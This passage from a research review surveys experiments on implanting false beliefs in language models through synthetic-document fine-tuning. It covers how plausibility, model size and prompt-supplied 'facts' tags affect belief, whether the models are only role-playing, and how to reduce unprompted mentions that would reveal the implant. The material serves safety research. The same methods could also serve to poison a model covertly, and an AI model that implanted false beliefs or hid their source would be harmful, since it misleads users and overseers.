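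Model size does not seem to protect against implausible claims. Wang and colleagues found that belief in their egregious claims stayed about the same across three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed them at least as much as the smaller ones did. Neither experiment tested the much stronger models that now exist.

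### Could the model be playing along?

A fine-tuned model might only be pretending to believe an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unmodified model to pretend that the claims were true. Like the fine-tuned models, it kept to the claims well when answering direct questions, but it dropped them much more often when the researchers asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the fine-tuned models also kept to technical falsehoods and false recent events more often than the unmodified model did.

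The researchers also fine-tuned a model directly to role-play, using conversations whose opening instructions told it that the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they removed those instructions, the model no longer expressed the claims. Training on ordinary documents still implanted most claims, even when the documents came with a warning that their contents were false. The warning weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

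These results are good evidence against role-play for the plausible claims. They are weaker evidence against it for claims like the inverse cube law, which a model may use in a calculation but reject in a comparison. Some of this could be ordinary inconsistency, since people also repeat things they would recognise as wrong if they checked, without pretending to believe them.

Implanted belief also depends on what else is in the conversation. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, the fine-tuned models abandoned many of their false claims. Slocum and colleagues point out that a search result describing the false world had a similarly large effect on the unmodified model, even though that model had learned the truth in pretraining. Models seem to defer to search results whether they are true or false, so abandoning a false claim after a search does not show that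 the implanted belief was shallow. The effect still matters in practice, since a search about gravity would immediately return the real law.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat whatever appears in a "facts" tag in its prompt as its own knowledge, which makes belief harder to distinguish from compliance. They generated about 10,000 false claims in the same four grades and wrote documents for each one. Each document came after a tag containing its claim, and the model was trained to predict only the document. They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

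On simple questions, the unmodified Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences or numerical estimates, the model used egregious claims, technical falsehoods and false past events nearly as often as models trained on those particular claims.

Claims about events after the training data ended were the exception, although they were supposed to be the easiest to implant. Because the model had no earlier knowledge of these events, it tended to say that they came from the prompt. Beliefs in these events and in egregious claims were also less robust when the researchers challenged the model. A more plausible claim is therefore not always easier to implant. Implanting can fail because the model already has a competing answer, as with gravity, or because it has no earlier knowledge of the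 subject, as with later events.

Sutradhar and Roger also tested 50 clearly false statements from two public datasets. Most were implausible claims about well-known people and places, such as that the Bollywood star Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. Qwen3-8B acted on these claims without citing the prompt about 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the researchers' own claims. The true facts might have been harder to displace because their subjects are famous, but the two sets of claims also differ in style and source.

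Further training that penalised any mention of the tag closed most of that gap. But it also trained the model directly on the behaviour the researchers were measuring, so a higher score might show only that the model had learned not to mention its source. The researchers therefore looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. Such words appeared when the unmodified model processed a false claim, but were rare in the trained models when the claim was in the tag. This suggests that the models did more than hide their doubts.

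The result may not extend to larger models. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the share of answers that followed the claim reached about 90%, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%. The model seems to have been following instructions more than believing the claim.

### How far the belief moves and where it ends up

An informal forum study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, reports that extreme beliefs move more than moderate ones. It used three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. A probe fitted to Spanish–English translations gave each statement a score from 0 to 1 for how true the model represented it as being. The table gives the scores for the implanted claims:

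| Claim | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and a very hot oven | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Sums have different answers in different places | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |

Training barely changed how the two models represented the dwarf planet claim, because both already represented it as true. Wang and colleagues had called the claim egregious, so a researcher's judgment of a claim can differ greatly from how a model represents it. Training shifted the cake claim much further, but both models still represented it as true less strongly than the other claims. The cake claim also had the fewest documents, 40,000 compared with 60,000 for the planet and 80,000 for the sums, so plausibility alone may not explain the order.

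For each claim, the study then looked at 20 statements that the claim made more likely, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated statements. For example, a new dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. In the smaller model, the average score of related statements rose for all three claims, by 0.05 to 0.27. In the larger model, it rose by 0.16 for the claim about sums and fell slightly for the other two.

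Among the related statements, those with low scores before training tended to rise most (rank correlation −0.67). The forum study presents this as evidence that confident beliefs are not resistant to change. But a statement that starts at 0.05 has far more room to rise than one at 0.95, and random error in the first measurement would also move extreme scores towards the middle. The unrelated statements showed no clear trend, so random error is less likely to explain the whole pattern. These results are preliminary and come from three claims and 360 scores.

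*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that implanting information through documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on conversations that expressed political beliefs did affect practical tasks. The study did not vary plausibility. It also measured attitudes instead of answers to factual questions, which might explain why Slocum and colleagues found wider effects. A false oven temperature would obviously change a recipe, but it is less clear what a critical view of factory farming should change in an unrelated task.

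### Raising the subject without being asked

Training a model on thousands of documents about one subject also leads it to mention that subject unprompted. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that a US Food and Drug Administration committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model might then mention Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in health policy.

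Believing the claim does not cause this. The researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. They also asked the same question with "true" in place of "false". The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases, which suggests that they readily produced the subject whether or not they treated the claim as true.

Two changes to the training made unprompted mentions much less common. One was to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, so the model also trained on other subjects. The other was to start each document with a fixed tag, without training the model to produce the tag. Many documents begin with the implanted claim, so training on them teaches a model to open with that claim. If a tag comes first, the model can learn to do this only after the tag, which ordinary conversations don't contain. With both changes,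 models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training, but they believed the claim nearly as deeply as models trained without the changes.

Using about 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced these mentions, but it weakened the belief. Plausibility is therefore indirectly linked to the mentions, because an egregious claim needs more documents to take hold, and more documents make a model more likely to raise the subject. The documents may also describe an egregious claim as surprising more often, and asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs was an effective way to uncover the implanted ones.

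Slocum and colleagues do not discuss whether implausible claims come up more often than plausible ones when the number of documents is the same. To find out, they would need to compare claims about equally familiar subjects, because a model has more occasions to mention cakes than Roman concrete.

### Why improbable words can spread while improbable claims fail

Sun and colleagues found that improbable words intrude more on unrelated questions, but Slocum and colleagues found that improbable claims take hold less well. Both can be right because Sun and colleagues measured the probability of one word at one point in a sentence, whereas Slocum and colleagues measured a choice between a false claim and a true one.

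A model could probably learn easily that Edith Marlow washed Fleming's glassware, since this contradicts nothing in particular, and her improbable name might also wrongly appear in other answers. It might be hard to teach the model that Taylor Swift discovered lysozyme, even if the wording made "Swift" predictable and the name rarely appeared in other answers.

The outcomes measured also differ. An intrusion score measures how many times more probable a word has become, mostly in questions where it is wrong. Belief tests measure how often the model prefers the false claim in questions where that claim matters. These measures can rank claims differently. In the forum study, the cake claim's score rose more than the dwarf planet claim's in both models but still ended up lower.

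The experiments also differed greatly in scale. Sun and colleagues presented one short text 20 to 40 times to models that were mostly small. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per claim and a 70-billion-parameter model, which gave the claim far more chance to affect what the model treated as true.

The simplified memory described earlier, in which part of any change carries over to questions with similar keys, shows how an implausible falsehood could spread further than a plausible one even though the model still rejects it on the original question. Suppose a model favours the true answer over an implausible one by a million to one, and training multiplies the false answer's odds by 100,000. The model still favours the true answer by ten to one. If a plausible false answer starts only ten to one behind, multiplying its odds by 100 is enough to put it ten to one ahead. On a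 neighbouring question with a key overlap of 0.2, the implausible answer's odds grow by a factor of 100,000 to the power 0.2, or 10, while the plausible answer's grow by a factor of only about 2.5.

These numbers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured intrusion and belief depth in the same models. The false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law would make a good test. Researchers could ask a model trained on it how a lamp's brightness changes with distance. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so answering "the cube" would show intrusion. They could then measure belief depth by asking the model to choose between the true and false laws of gravity. Repeating this with more plausible claims, while keeping the key words equally improbable, would show whether absurd claims spread further but are believed less deeply.
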